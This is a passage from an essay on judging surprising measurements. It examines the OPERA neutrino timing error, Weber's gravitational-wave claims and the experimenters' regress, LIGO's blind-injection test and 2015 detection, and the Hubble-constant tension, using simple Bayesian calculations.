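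*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes how the team timed the neutrinos. A CERN accelerator fired protons at a graphite target in pulses of 10.5 microseconds. The collisions made short-lived particles, which decayed into neutrinos in a tunnel a kilometre long. The team could not time a single neutrino accurately, because any proton in a pulse could have led to it and each pulse lasted about 170 times as long as the effect they went on to report. Instead, they recorded the shape of each proton pulse that led to a detection, added the shapes together, and compared the total with the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos. The time shift that best lined up the two curves gave the flight time.

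This method needed clocks at both ends that agreed to within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Each site had a GPS receiver and a caesium atomic clock. The Swiss metrology institute calibrated the two systems, and its German counterpart checked the link between them with portable equipment. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 centimetres. GPS signals do not reach a detector under a mountain, so an 8.3 km optical fibre carried the time from the surface to OPERA's master clock. The signal took 40,996 nanoseconds to get there, and the analysis had to correct for the delay.

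The team also worked blind, using old calibration figures from 2006 until the rest of the work was complete, so that nobody could steer the analysis towards a preferred answer. In a revised version of the paper from later that autumn, the blind figure was 1,043.4 nanoseconds and the corrections came to 985.6. Blinding does not protect against an error in one of the corrections, because they are all applied at the end, including any that are wrong.

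The trip takes about 2.4 milliseconds at the speed of light. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than that, a lead of about 18 metres. That would make them faster than light by 25 parts in a million.

### What "six sigma" excludes

The result had a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds, which reflects the limited number of neutrinos, and a systematic error of 7.4. The systematic figure combined twelve known sources of error, the largest of which was 5 nanoseconds, for the monitor that recorded the proton pulses. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

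√(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 nanoseconds

60.7 / 10.1 ≈ 6.0

Physicists call one standard error a sigma, so the neutrinos were six sigma early. If the errors follow a bell curve, chance produces a deviation that large about one time in a billion. As Physics World reported, this figure persuaded most of the collaboration that the result was solid enough to publish.

The calculation assumes that the list of errors is complete and that each entry is right. The list included the 8.3 km fibre, with an error of 1 nanosecond, but the fibre's delay was wrong by 73 nanoseconds, 73 times the listed error. The entry covered how precisely the team had measured the fibre in 2006 and 2007, but not the chance that the delay had changed since.

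A rough calculation like the one in the previous section can compare the explanations. Suppose the prior probability of faster-than-light neutrinos is one in a million, an experiment this complicated has a 1 in 100 chance of an undetected timing fault, and one in ten such faults would produce a shift of about this size. These numbers are illustrative, though a 1 in 100 chance is roughly right if each of the twelve entries had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious undetected mistake.

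| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance of such a reading if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos outrun light | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Unfound timing fault | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance alone | Nearly 1 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The fault is about 1,000 times more probable than the discovery, even though the reading has raised the probability of the discovery from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The table also overstates the probability of the discovery, because it assumes that faster-than-light neutrinos would have arrived early by this amount. The six-sigma significance affects only the last row. With these inputs, once the result reaches about three sigma, chance is less probable than a fault, and collecting more neutrinos makes little difference.

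The answer changes with the inputs. A physicist who gave faster-than-light travel a prior of 1 in 1,000 would consider the two main explanations equally likely after seeing the result. With the original prior, a fault would still be ten times more probable than the discovery even if the chance of an unfound fault were only 1 in 10,000. If, in addition, only 1 fault in 1,000 would give a shift of this size, the discovery would be favored by ten to one. To believe the result, a physicist had to be either quite open to overturning relativity or extremely confident in the cables and clocks.

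There were specific reasons to doubt the result before seeing the data. In 1987 detectors caught neutrinos from an exploding star, and their arrival time showed that their speed differed from that of light by at most 2 parts in a billion. If they had exceeded the speed of light by as much as OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light. Those neutrinos had over a thousand times less energy than OPERA's, so an effect that grew with energy could have been too small to detect in 1987. Adam and colleagues looked for such growth in their own data. In the revised version of their paper, neutrinos below 20 GeV (a unit of particle energy) were 54.7 nanoseconds early and those above 20 GeV were 68.1 nanoseconds early. Each figure had an error of nearly 20 nanoseconds, too large to show a trend.

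### The decision to publish

The argument over publication in early September became so heated that the collaboration settled it by a vote. Its spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato of the University of Bern, proposed posting a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed), presenting the result in seminars, and submitting it to a journal later. A majority agreed. Each researcher then chose whether to sign, and about ten senior members of the roughly 170-person collaboration did not. Several of the 30 group leaders had opposed any release without further tests. By October one unnamed member had told Physics World that up to half the collaboration opposed submitting to a journal immediately.

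The opponents wanted further checks, which could take several months. These included timing the arrivals from the electric charge that particles released in the detector, instead of from the light, and repeating the statistical fit independently. Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group and did not sign, said many colleagues were convinced that any mistake found later would not be OPERA's. She was not convinced: "There are so many things that people outside can't check." Laura Patrizii, who led the Bologna group and did sign, said nobody suspected a hidden mistake, but some would feel more at ease with independent checks.

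Ereditato replied that the checks would continue alongside the journal submission. "As experimentalists we have done everything we can", he said, adding that no outsider had yet produced a "smoking gun". In the announcement, which Claveau quotes, OPERA said it was "looking forward to independent measurements". The preprint reported an effect that the team could not explain with known errors, and left open the possibility of unknown ones.

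The disagreement was largely about who was likely to find a fault if there was one. Outsiders could examine whatever the preprint described. *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity* (2011) examined the statistical method, and Claveau cites an early critic, Contaldi, who suspected a problem with the synchronisation of the clocks. Contaldi suspected the right part of the experiment, but readers of the preprint could not inspect a connector at the master clock.

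CERN quickly helped address the statistical doubt. For two weeks from late October it sent protons in bunches only 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, so that each neutrino could be matched to its own bunch. OPERA kept 20 neutrinos from this run, which arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average, with a statistical error of 3.7. The revised preprint gave 57.8 nanoseconds for the main data, with a significance of 6.2 sigma. The retest was a good check of the statistical fit, but it timed the neutrinos with the same fibre and clock, so it made the false result look stronger.

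### A loose fibre and a fast clock

In December 2011, after the year's beam had ended, OPERA's members measured the fibre again. They sent a pulse down the working fibre and a spare at the same time, and measured the difference between the two travel times underground. They then sent a pulse down the working fibre and back up the spare, which gave the sum of the two times. They added the sum and the difference and halved the result to get the working fibre's delay, which was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006.

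By mid-February the team had found the cause, an optical cable that was not properly connected at the master clock. Too little light reached the receiver, so its electrical signal rose more slowly and triggered the clock late. The clock therefore ran 73 nanoseconds behind, so each neutrino's time stamp was too early by the same amount. When the team connected the cable properly, the delay returned to its old value.

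The second fault worked in the opposite direction. The master clock gained 124 nanoseconds per second between resets, which came every 0.6 seconds, so it stamped neutrinos up to 74 nanoseconds late, depending on when in the cycle they arrived. Reich's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* puts the net error from the two faults at around 60 nanoseconds. The collaboration disclosed both faults on 22 February 2012, before it knew their size. Physics World's *Doubts grow over superluminal-neutrino result* explained at the time that one of them might have hidden part of the effect.

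Commissariat (2012), in *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?*, suggests that this partial cancellation helped the mistake survive, because the cable fault alone would have given a larger and less believable figure. That seems doubtful, since the cable fault alone would have made the neutrinos appear about 73 nanoseconds early, a fifth more than the published 60, and the group would probably have published that figure too.

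Better evidence that the fibre fault had been present throughout came from LVD, a detector built to watch for exploding stars, about 160 metres from OPERA in the same underground laboratory. The mountain is thin in one horizontal direction, so a few high-energy muons (particles from cosmic rays) come through it sideways and cross both detectors. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up using high energy horizontal*, compared the two detectors' clocks using 306 of these muons. Between August 2008 and December 2011, the time difference was 73 nanoseconds larger than in the periods before and after, with an error of 9. That interval covers all the neutrino data behind the announcement. The comparison used neither the beam from CERN nor the distance to it, so errors in those could not affect it. The muons also showed the clock's drift,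 at 114 nanoseconds per second with an error of 14.

Most of these muons had passed through the detectors before the announcement. The averages that Agafonova and colleagues give for each period imply a shift of about 70 nanoseconds in the 190 muons detected by the end of 2010. The clock drift was present before and after the fibre came loose, so it would hardly have affected this comparison. The two groups had wanted the coincidences to study cosmic-ray showers, and looked for a timing shift only after OPERA found trouble with its hardware.

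In July 2012 Adam and colleagues published a corrected analysis of the original data. The neutrinos were now 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light. The average for the 20 neutrinos from the special run moved from 62.1 nanoseconds early to 1.9 late. The team could correct the data because the faults had shifted the timings by measurable amounts. It also raised its estimate of the error from the fibre from 1 nanosecond to 3.7.

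### ICARUS and partial independence

ICARUS, a liquid-argon detector in the same laboratory, had also recorded neutrinos from the special run. In March 2012, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS* that seven of these neutrinos arrived 0.3 nanoseconds early on average, with a statistical error of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 9.0. If neutrinos really arrived 60 nanoseconds early, this average would be almost six sigma too low.

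ICARUS was only partly independent of OPERA. Both used the same beam, the same timing equipment at CERN, the GPS link that OPERA and CERN had set up, and the distance survey made for OPERA. ICARUS had its own detector and electronics, and in December 2011 its team had measured the delay of its timing signal from the surface. A mistake in the survey or the GPS link would have shifted both results by the same amount, but a loose connector at OPERA's master clock affected only OPERA.

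How much this matters depends on where the faults are likely to be. Suppose, as before, that each experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes neutrinos look 60 nanoseconds early, and that some of this risk comes from equipment both experiments use. If ICARUS had agreed with OPERA, the odds would have been as follows.

| Share of the fault risk that lies in common equipment | Odds of faults against faster-than-light travel, if both read 60 nanoseconds early |
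|---|---|
| All of it | 1,000 to 1 |
| Half | 500 to 1 |
| A tenth | About 100 to 1 |
| A hundredth | About 11 to 1 |
| None | Even |

Agreement between two fully independent experiments would have made the discovery as likely as not. If half the risk of a fault had been common to both experiments, agreement would only have halved the odds against the discovery. Even a little shared equipment limits how much can be concluded from agreement, because a single fault in it could explain both readings.

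This limit doesn't apply when the instruments disagree. If half the risk is shared and a fault in the other direction is equally likely, the ICARUS reading raises the odds against faster-than-light neutrinos from 1,000 to 1 to about a million to 1. It also makes a shared fault about 2,000 times less likely than a fault in OPERA's own equipment. So a partly independent instrument can show roughly where a fault is, as long as the fault is in a part the two instruments don't share.

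Claveau used OPERA as another example against Bovens and Hartmann's coin model. Claveau thought physicists would have been indifferent if the team had repeated the identical experiment and got the same reading, because they suspected a systematic error that would recur. The top row of the table likewise shows the odds staying at 1,000 to 1. The special run in the autumn of 2011 was close to this imagined case. It removed one suspicion by changing the shape of the pulses, but it relied on the same timing chain at Gran Sasso.

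The exceptions Claveau found among partly independent instruments matter little here. They never arise when the prior trust in each instrument is above 0.18, and physicists trusted OPERA and ICARUS far more than that.

ICARUS had also tested the claim without timing the neutrinos. Two theorists, Cohen and Glashow, argued that neutrinos moving faster than light should lose energy by emitting pairs of electrons and positrons. ICARUS searched for such pairs in the same beam and found none, which limited any excess speed to 2.5 parts in 100 million, about a thousandth of OPERA's figure. Clock or distance errors could not affect this test, but it depended on the theorists' argument holding for particles that would already have violated the accepted laws of physics.

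CERN sent another bunched beam in May 2012. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector in the CNGS beam* (2012) reports that the arrival times of 25 neutrinos differed on average by 0.10 nanoseconds from those expected at the speed of light, with a systematic error of 2.39 nanoseconds and a smaller statistical error. OPERA also repeated its measurement with dedicated data, as Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) describe in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*.

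### Whether publishing was a mistake

In late March 2012 the collaboration's board, which represents its member institutions, voted on motions of no confidence in Ereditato and in Dario Autiero, the physics coordinator. Gizmodo's *Two leaders of “Faster-Than-Light” Neutrino Team Resign*, citing the journal *Science*, reports that 16 of 29 group leaders voted against them. That was short of the two-thirds needed to remove them, but both resigned. The vote is weak evidence on whether publication was wrong. Autiero said there had always been tensions in the group, and Ereditato complained in a public letter of sensational coverage and the pressure it had caused. An unnamed member told *Science* that many were unhappy with how the two men had handled the announcement, but people could object to that without thinking the preprint should have been withheld.

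Ereditato continued to defend the decision, saying it was right to release an "uncomfortable" result for scrutiny and then look for an error that might explain it. The scrutiny did produce new evidence. Antonello and colleagues write that OPERA's result prompted the new measurements, and without the special beam ICARUS would not have had its seven precisely timed neutrinos. Requiring groups to explain an anomaly before they publish it would also delay genuine discoveries the longest, because no fault explains them.

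However, OPERA's own members found the fault, as Hagner's argument implied. They found it with a technique they had used on the same fibre in 2006. The theoretical physicist Matthew Strassler, whom Reich quotes, praised the detective work but asked why the team had not made these checks before going public. ICARUS reported only after OPERA had disclosed both faults, so its result confirmed the explanation but did not lead to it.

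However, waiting for the checks the dissenters proposed might not have helped. The charge-based timing relied on the same master clock and the same fibre, and a second statistical fit would have started from the same wrong time stamps. Waiting would have helped only if someone had also measured the fibre again. This might well have happened, because the charge-based analysis required measuring the cabling painstakingly.

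The case for waiting a little longer still seems stronger. If a fault was far more probable than a discovery, the most useful next step was to remeasure every link in the timing chain, which the collaboration could do without announcing the result. Another group was unlikely to publish first, because MINOS expected to need four to six months just to test the claim and would not have been precise enough to confirm it. Both OPERA and LVD had been collecting muon times since 2007, so OPERA could also have asked LVD for its data before the announcement.

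## Gravitational-wave detectors and the problem of checking an instrument when the answer is unknown

Physicists could doubt OPERA's timing because relativity gave them a well-tested answer to compare it with. The first people to look for gravitational waves had no such answer. General relativity predicts these faint ripples in space, which spread out from accelerating masses, but in the 1960s nobody had recorded one, so a team could not test its detector on a real wave of known strength.

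### Weber's bars

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built the first detectors, aluminium cylinders about two metres long and one metre across. He fitted them with sensors that could register minute changes in length, according to the American Physical Society (APS). A wave of the right frequency, about 1,660 cycles a second, would make a bar ring slightly. Heat and electrical noise also produce jumps in the signal, so Weber placed bars 1,000 km apart, in Maryland and at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and looked for moments when both signals jumped together. He counted 17 significant coincidences in the first three months of 1969, according to Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660‐Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* (1969).

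Some coincidences happen by chance. Weber's group estimated how many by shifting one bar's record several seconds relative to the other's and counting the matches again. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and covers 1,000 km in about three thousandths of a second, so matches between shifted records must be accidents. If the unshifted records match more often than the shifted ones, the excess is the evidence for waves.

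Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, says Weber's events came about 1,000 times more often than calculations from general relativity allowed. They also seemed to follow a 24-hour cycle, peaking when the bars were best placed to detect waves from the centre of the galaxy. James Levine, who later helped build a rival detector at IBM, recalled that this cycle was the main reason he and others tried to replicate the results. The cycle should have made them suspicious, because gravitational waves pass straight through the Earth and would have produced a 12-hour cycle. The pattern later disappeared from Weber's data.

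Groups in Moscow, Yorktown Heights, Rochester, Munich and Glasgow and at Bell Labs failed to confirm Weber's signals, according to *The Search for Gravitational Waves*. Most of their detectors differed from his in some way. The exception was a joint experiment in Munich and Frascati, near Rome, whose builders copied Weber's bars as closely as they could, according to *Gravitational-wave research as an emerging field in the Max Planck Society* (2020). In 1974 Weber claimed that this was the only other experiment to have seen a significant number of coincidences. But its final report, which Franklin quotes, did not find "the slightest hint" of anything affecting both detectors at once.

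### The alleged faults

Richard Garwin, who worked with Levine at IBM, attacked Weber's analysis in a letter of December 1974. Physics Today printed the letter with Weber's reply under the title *Detection of gravity waves challenged*.

Garwin's first charge was that Weber's program contained an error, which David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found. The program divided the data into records of 1,000 bins, each a tenth of a second long. If one bar jumped in the first or last bin of a record, the program paired that jump with the next one in the other bar, whenever it came, and counted them as simultaneous. This error had created nearly all the supposed coincidences on Douglass's tape, which covered four days in June 1973. Weber's group corrected the program within a week. Weber replied that other laboratories had since checked the same tape and agreed on eight real events a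 day, in line with his published rate. He added that two of those laboratories had at first made larger errors than his.

The second charge was that Weber had matched jumps that happened four hours apart. He had told meetings of an excess of coincidences, significant at 2.6 sigma, between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar in Rochester. But one laboratory had recorded its times in Eastern Daylight Time and the other in Greenwich Mean Time, and Weber's group had assumed both used the same time zone. Weber answered that he had never claimed this comparison as a positive result, and that the corrected data showed an even larger excess.

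Garwin also suspected that Weber's group chose its thresholds, the size a jump must reach to count, after seeing the data. Levine showed how much this could matter by splitting two streams of random numbers into 40 segments. In each segment he tried three thresholds for each stream and kept whichever of the nine combinations gave the largest excess of coincidences. Chance alone should have produced 1,811 coincidences, with a standard error of 42. Levine got 258 more than that, an excess of about six standard errors, though the data contained only noise.

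Picking the best of nine had raised the count in each segment by only about one of that segment's standard errors. But the choice pushed every segment in the same direction. Over 40 segments the bias grows 40 times, while random scatter grows only by the square root of 40:

40 / √40 ≈ 6.3 sigma

Levine's simulation shows that tuning thresholds could produce a result like Weber's, but not that Weber tuned them, which he denied. In 1976 he published nine days of data analysed at a range of thresholds, with an excess of at least 2.1 sigma at all of them and more than 4 sigma at some. Franklin notes that nobody answered this defence, and that the only way to check it may have been to let another physicist reanalyse Weber's data. Weber's evidence was also limited because he applied every threshold to the same nine days of data, so a chance excess at one threshold would probably appear at neighbouring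 ones too.

Finally, Garwin argued that Weber's excess was too narrow. It fell within a single tenth of a second, but Weber's electronic filter would have spread a real signal over several tenths. If Levine's simulation of the filter was accurate, gravitational waves could not have produced the published graph.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the scientists during the dispute and drew a general argument from it in 1985. A good detector gives the right answer, but nobody can use that test to pick out the good detectors, because they are built to find out whether waves of this strength reach the Earth. If the waves are there, Weber's bars work and the other detectors are too insensitive or badly run, and if they aren't, the others work and Weber's bars are at fault. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. He argued that evidence alone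 could not break it and that scientists had to break it by negotiation, influenced by their careers and other interests. In this case he gave the decisive role to a critic whose rhetoric encouraged everyone to see the fault in Weber's results and not in their own.

Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replied that physicists had rejected Weber's claim for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, lists them. The critics exchanged data and programs, confirmed one another's results, and found specific errors in Weber's work. They also ran Weber's preferred analysis method on their own data, in case their method was missing something, and still found no signal. They calibrated their bars by injecting pulses of known energy, which they could detect. Weber's method failed to detect such pulses, whether he or they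 used it.

Weber explained this failure by supposing that real gravitational waves lasted longer than the test pulses, and that his method was better at finding long ones. Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, argues that calibration need not have settled anything, because one can always dispute, as Weber did, whether the artificial pulse resembles a gravitational wave. On this view, Weber weakened his own position by accepting the test, and could have rejected even a test that used gravity itself. *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) describes such a test, in which Weber and his student Sinsky vibrated one bar close to another. The first bar's changing gravitational pull set the second ringing, and the measured response was within 3 per cent of the calculated one. Collins points out that the second bar was responding to the ordinary pull of a nearby mass, not to a wave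 that had crossed space.

Franklin concedes part of this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he calls the gravitational-wave case atypical, because in most experiments nobody doubts that the calibration signal resembles the real one. Collins denies ever saying that Weber's critics were irrational. In a later joint chapter, Franklin and Collins say they still disagree about method and about what the participants intended. Collins also notes in the chapter that other physicists had criticised five of the six failed replications.

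The regress applies to only some of Franklin's reasons. We can see that jumps four hours apart are not one wave, or that a program has paired jumps that didn't coincide, without knowing what a gravitational wave looks like. In both cases the right answer was certainly negative, but Weber's analysis returned a positive. A 2.6-sigma excess occurs by chance about once in 200 attempts, so the clock mistake alone doesn't prove that the analysis was biased. But the clock mistake and the programming error together leave little reason to believe the coincidences.

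It is harder to show that the waves were absent. The null results are evidence of this only if the other bars would have responded to real waves, and test pulses can show this only if they resemble real waves closely enough. The critics still had the better case, because Weber had claimed so many events. According to a LIGO talk (2014), a month without detections was enough to contradict him. At eight a day, a month would contain about 240 events. To explain why the other groups saw none of them, a defender of Weber had to suppose that the waves were strong and frequent and that they affected his bars in a way no test pulse could imitate.

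### The gauge that checks itself

Philosophers call a simpler form of the circle bootstrapping. In Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000, a driver trusts her fuel gauge without ever having checked it. She sees that it reads full, concludes that the tank is full, and infers from the match that the gauge was right. After doing this every day for a month, she concludes from its perfect record that the gauge is reliable.

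The reasoning is clearly flawed, though each step looks harmless. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has no evidence that the process is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem affects any theory that lets us learn from a source, including our own eyesight, before we know it is reliable. Jonathan Weisberg located the fault in the chain of inference. A reading of full is not evidence that the gauge works, and it doesn't become evidence when the driver first infers that the tank is full.

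Suppose, in the model from the first section, that the gauge has a 0.9 chance of being reliable, the tank is full half the time, and a broken gauge reads full half the time at random. A working gauge and a broken one are then equally likely to read full, so a full reading leaves the probability that the gauge is reliable at 0.9. Comparing the reading with a belief taken from that same reading also leaves it at 0.9, however many times we do it, because the two are certain to agree.

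Now suppose the driver puts a dipstick in the tank. A working gauge always matches the dipstick, but a broken one matches half the time. One match raises the odds that the gauge works from 9:1 to 18:1, a probability of about 0.95, and ten matches raise them to about 9,200:1. The dipstick is a real check because a broken gauge could fail it. At least one check should be on an empty tank, in case the gauge is stuck on full.

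The rule that an instrument's own results can't validate it has an exception. Galileo had no second instrument to confirm the moons he saw around Jupiter. But the spots of light moved like a small planetary system and obeyed Kepler's third law, which relates a moon's distance from its planet to the time it takes to orbit. A flawed telescope would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a legitimate way of arguing from results to their own validity. The argument isn't circular, because the pattern might not have appeared. Weber attempted the same argument with the 24-hour cycle in his results.

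A gravitational-wave group in Weber's position could therefore look for a pattern that no fault would imitate, test its analysis on data that could not contain a wave, and add artificial signals to see whether it found them. LIGO, the American project that eventually detected gravitational waves, did all three.

### The Big Dog

LIGO has two detectors about 3,000 km apart, at Hanford in Washington state and Livingston in Louisiana. Each splits a laser beam between two perpendicular arms four kilometres long, reflects the light off mirrors and compares the returning beams. A passing gravitational wave stretches one arm while it shortens the other. Even the first version could detect movements one ten-thousandth the width of a proton.

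The team regularly injected simulated signals to check that the analysis found them. But an analyst who knows that a signal is coming will look harder for it. LIGO and its European partner Virgo therefore arranged a blind test for the observing run of 2009 and 2010. A few members could secretly add false signals and would record what they had done in a sealed envelope. The analysts knew that there might be one false signal, several or none.

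On 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors recorded a strong signal that rose in pitch, as theory predicts for two dense stars or black holes spiralling together. Scientists on duty noticed it within minutes. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they named it the Big Dog and asked for several telescopes to search that part of the sky for a flash. The signal was weaker in the Virgo detector and absent from a less sensitive German one. In the following months, according to LIGO's own account, the teams calculated that noise would imitate the signal about once in 7,000 years, and they could think of no fault that would have affected sites so far apart at the same moment.

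They then wrote the discovery paper. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, two members recall agonising over whether its title should claim a detection, an observation, a discovery or only evidence. They settled on "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves from a Black Hole Binary Coalescence". After an internal committee reviewed the work, the collaborations voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in a room in Arcadia, California, and another 100 on video, LIGO's director Jay Marx opened the envelope, revealing that the Big Dog was a false signal.

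The injection itself contained two errors. Its creators meant to simulate a neutron star merging with a black hole, far from Canis Major. But their software used an outdated model of the wave, which made the signal look like a merger of two black holes, and it had a sign error for one detector, which moved the apparent source across the sky. Once the analysts allowed for both mistakes, they recovered the right values. An error in the calibration signal can evidently mislead analysts as much as an error in the instrument.

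The exercise tested the people as well as the equipment, from the movement of the detector to the final vote. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, says the main benefit was that the collaboration agreed for the first time on how much evidence it would require. He also thinks the possibility of an injection protected the analysts from wishful thinking, because everyone had a reason to doubt the signal. But an analyst who assumed the signal was fake might not have bothered to investigate it.

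The test could not show that real gravitational waves look like the injected signal. That signal and the analysts' search templates both came from general relativity, so Collins's objection to calibration pulses applies here too. The test also did not show that the group would reject a false alarm caused by a fault, because the injection was designed to be indistinguishable from a real event. Because there was only one trial, a group that missed half of all such signals would still have had an even chance of passing.

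### The checks before the 2016 announcement

On 14 September 2015, just as the upgraded detectors were coming into operation, a strong signal appeared at both sites. In LIGO's *New Territory*, one member recalls immediately concluding that someone had injected it without telling the others. Weinstein lists the checks that followed. The managers said they had not set up a blind-injection team. The analysts asked to see the data channel that records injections and found nothing in it. They then considered whether a disgruntled former employee could have faked the signal and hidden the traces, but could not work out how to do it themselves.

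Other members checked the equipment. An internal LIGO report confirms that the software running the detectors showed no significant anomalies and that the time stamps at both sites were valid, the kind of check that would have caught OPERA's error. Abbott et al. (2016) report in *Characterization of transient noise in Advanced LIGO* that the detectors were operating normally and that environmental disturbances could be ruled out.

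To estimate how often noise would produce such a coincidence, the analysts used a refined form of Weber's method. They shifted one detector's data against the other's in steps of at least a tenth of a second. Light takes a hundredth of a second to travel between the sites, so any coincidence that remained had to be noise. Ten days contain about 8.6 million such steps, and each step pairs the data differently. Together the pairings amount to about 240,000 years of data with no real coincidences, so a few days of observation can support a claim that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 200,000 years.

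A loud signal complicates the estimate of noise. When the analysts shift the data, they pair the signal in one detector with ordinary noise in the other, creating false coincidences that they call "little dogs". If the signal is real, these inflate the estimate and the analysts should remove them, but removing them assumes that the signal is real, which is what they are trying to establish. Weinstein knows of no right answer and recommends calculating the result both ways. This is a small regress within the analysis, but it is harmless if the signal stands out in both calculations.

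Shifting the data also can't reveal a disturbance that reaches both detectors at once, because the shift separates the traces it leaves in each. Weinstein names lightning and the shared GPS timing system as possible sources, and says the team found no evidence that either had produced a false event. The team had reason to check, because a shared disturbance had contributed to a false event in 2003. One event passed a strictly blind search that year, with all the rules fixed in advance, but it came from a propeller plane that a lost pilot had flown low over Hanford. Hanford then had two detectors side by side, and the noise affected both, while a small fluctuation at Livingston happened to match. Microphones on site had clearly recorded the plane, but nobody had written a rule to exclude aircraft, because private planes are not allowed there. Some members wanted to keep the event in the results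 because it had passed the rules, while those who had built the instruments thought that absurd.

LIGO announced the detection in February 2016, five months after the signal. It could base the claim on a single event partly because physicists already expected gravitational waves to exist, since the orbits of paired neutron stars shrink at the rate they would if they were losing energy to such waves. Weinstein points out that if the waves did not exist, the event would have been noise however small the calculated chance of a false alarm. The analysts also had an argument like Galileo's, because the signal had the predicted shape and appeared at both sites within the time light takes to travel between them.

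### Open and closed evidential cultures

Between Weber's bars and LIGO's success, groups with improved bars disagreed about when to publish. *The Meaning of Data* (Collins 1998) compares laboratories in Frascati and in Perth, Australia, with one at Louisiana State University. Frascati and Perth were willing to publish a suggestive excess of coincidences and let other physicists judge it. Collins calls this an open evidential culture, in which the scientific community is responsible for deciding what a result means. Louisiana had a closed culture, in which the laboratory took on that responsibility itself and held a result back until its own members were sure.

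A coincidence requires at least two bars, so each group needed a partner's data to get a result. The Louisiana group used this to impose its standard. It supplied its data as a loop with 1,000 possible starting points, only one of them true. A partner who didn't know the true starting point couldn't adjust thresholds to increase the excess there, which removed the bias that Levine had demonstrated with random numbers. Collins connects the closed culture with the rise of LIGO, an expensive project whose funding was the background to the dispute.

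The record of the bar detectors supports the closed culture on accuracy. According to the blog Shells and Pebbles, fifteen papers by 2004 contained six claims of detection, and other scientists came to treat all six as null results. But Weber's premature claim also brought people into the field, and he would never have published it if he had waited until he was sure of a real signal. Two of his critics, Tyson and Giffard, wrote in 1978 that none of the research would have been happening without his pioneering experiments.

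A group chooses separately when to announce a result and how much to let others check. LIGO waited before announcing, but it also released data. *Grave Wave Doubts* (2018), a critic's blog post, complains that the release left out part of what outsiders needed to reproduce the analysis. It argues that a group's exclusive use of its data should end the day the group announces a result. Weber announced early, and Garwin accused him of publishing only the periods that showed an excess. But Weber also sent copies of at least one tape to other laboratories, and Douglass found the programming error on a Maryland tape.

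## The Hubble constant and measurements that cannot all be right

LIGO's physicists had to decide whether a single signal was real, whereas astronomers have hundreds of measurements of the Hubble constant, many of which contradict each other. The constant is the present rate at which the universe is expanding. A value of 70 means that a galaxy one megaparsec away (about 3.3 million light years) recedes at about 70 kilometres a second, and one twice as far away recedes twice as fast.

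A galaxy's speed is fairly easy to measure from its light, but its distance is hard to measure, and an error in the distances shifts the Hubble constant by the same proportion. In *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant*, Gueguen (2022) traces the dispute over the constant's value from Edwin Hubble's first measurement in the 1920s to a quarrel over method between Allan Sandage and Gérard de Vaucouleurs in the 1970s. Many estimates published until about 2000 differed by several times their stated errors, according to *Median Statistics, H_0, and the Accelerating Universe*.

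Today, two methods disagree. The distance ladder uses nearby stars of known brightness to calibrate exploding stars in more distant galaxies, and gives about 73.0 ± 1.0. The other method fits cosmologists' standard model to the pattern in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and calculates what the expansion rate should be now, which gives about 67.4 ± 0.5. The gap is 5.6, and the combined error is √(1.0² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, so the two values differ by 5 sigma.

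Newer data have not resolved the disagreement. In 2025 the South Pole Telescope team got 66.7 ± 0.6 from its own map of the microwave background, while a large group of distance-ladder specialists combined their methods and got 73.5 ± 0.8, almost 7 sigma higher. Wendy Freedman's group in Chicago, which also uses a distance ladder, got 70.4 ± 1.9 in the same year, within 2 sigma of both.

### Sorting the good from the bad

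In the 1990s, measurements of the Hubble constant disagreed by about 20 per cent, and astronomers argued over which ones to throw out. Press (1996), in *Understanding Data Better with Bayesian and Global Statistical Methods*, proposed keeping all of them and treating it as unknown whether each one was sound. This applies the earlier idea of an instrument with uncertain reliability to many instruments that return numbers.

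Press worked out the method with Chris Kochanek. The method treats each measurement as either good, meaning its stated error is right, or bad, meaning it could be a long way off. For any candidate value H of the constant, G is the probability of the reported number if the measurement is good, and B is the probability if it is bad. G comes from a bell curve as wide as the stated error, and B comes from a much wider one. Press describes the width of the wider curve as the range in which a wrong result could plausibly have got past a journal's referees.

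The share of good measurements, p, is also unknown. If we knew p, each measurement would contribute a factor of pG + (1 − p)B. We don't, so we average over the possible values of p:

P(H | data) ∝ P(H) × average over p of { [pG₁ + (1 − p)B₁] × [pG₂ + (1 − p)B₂] × … }

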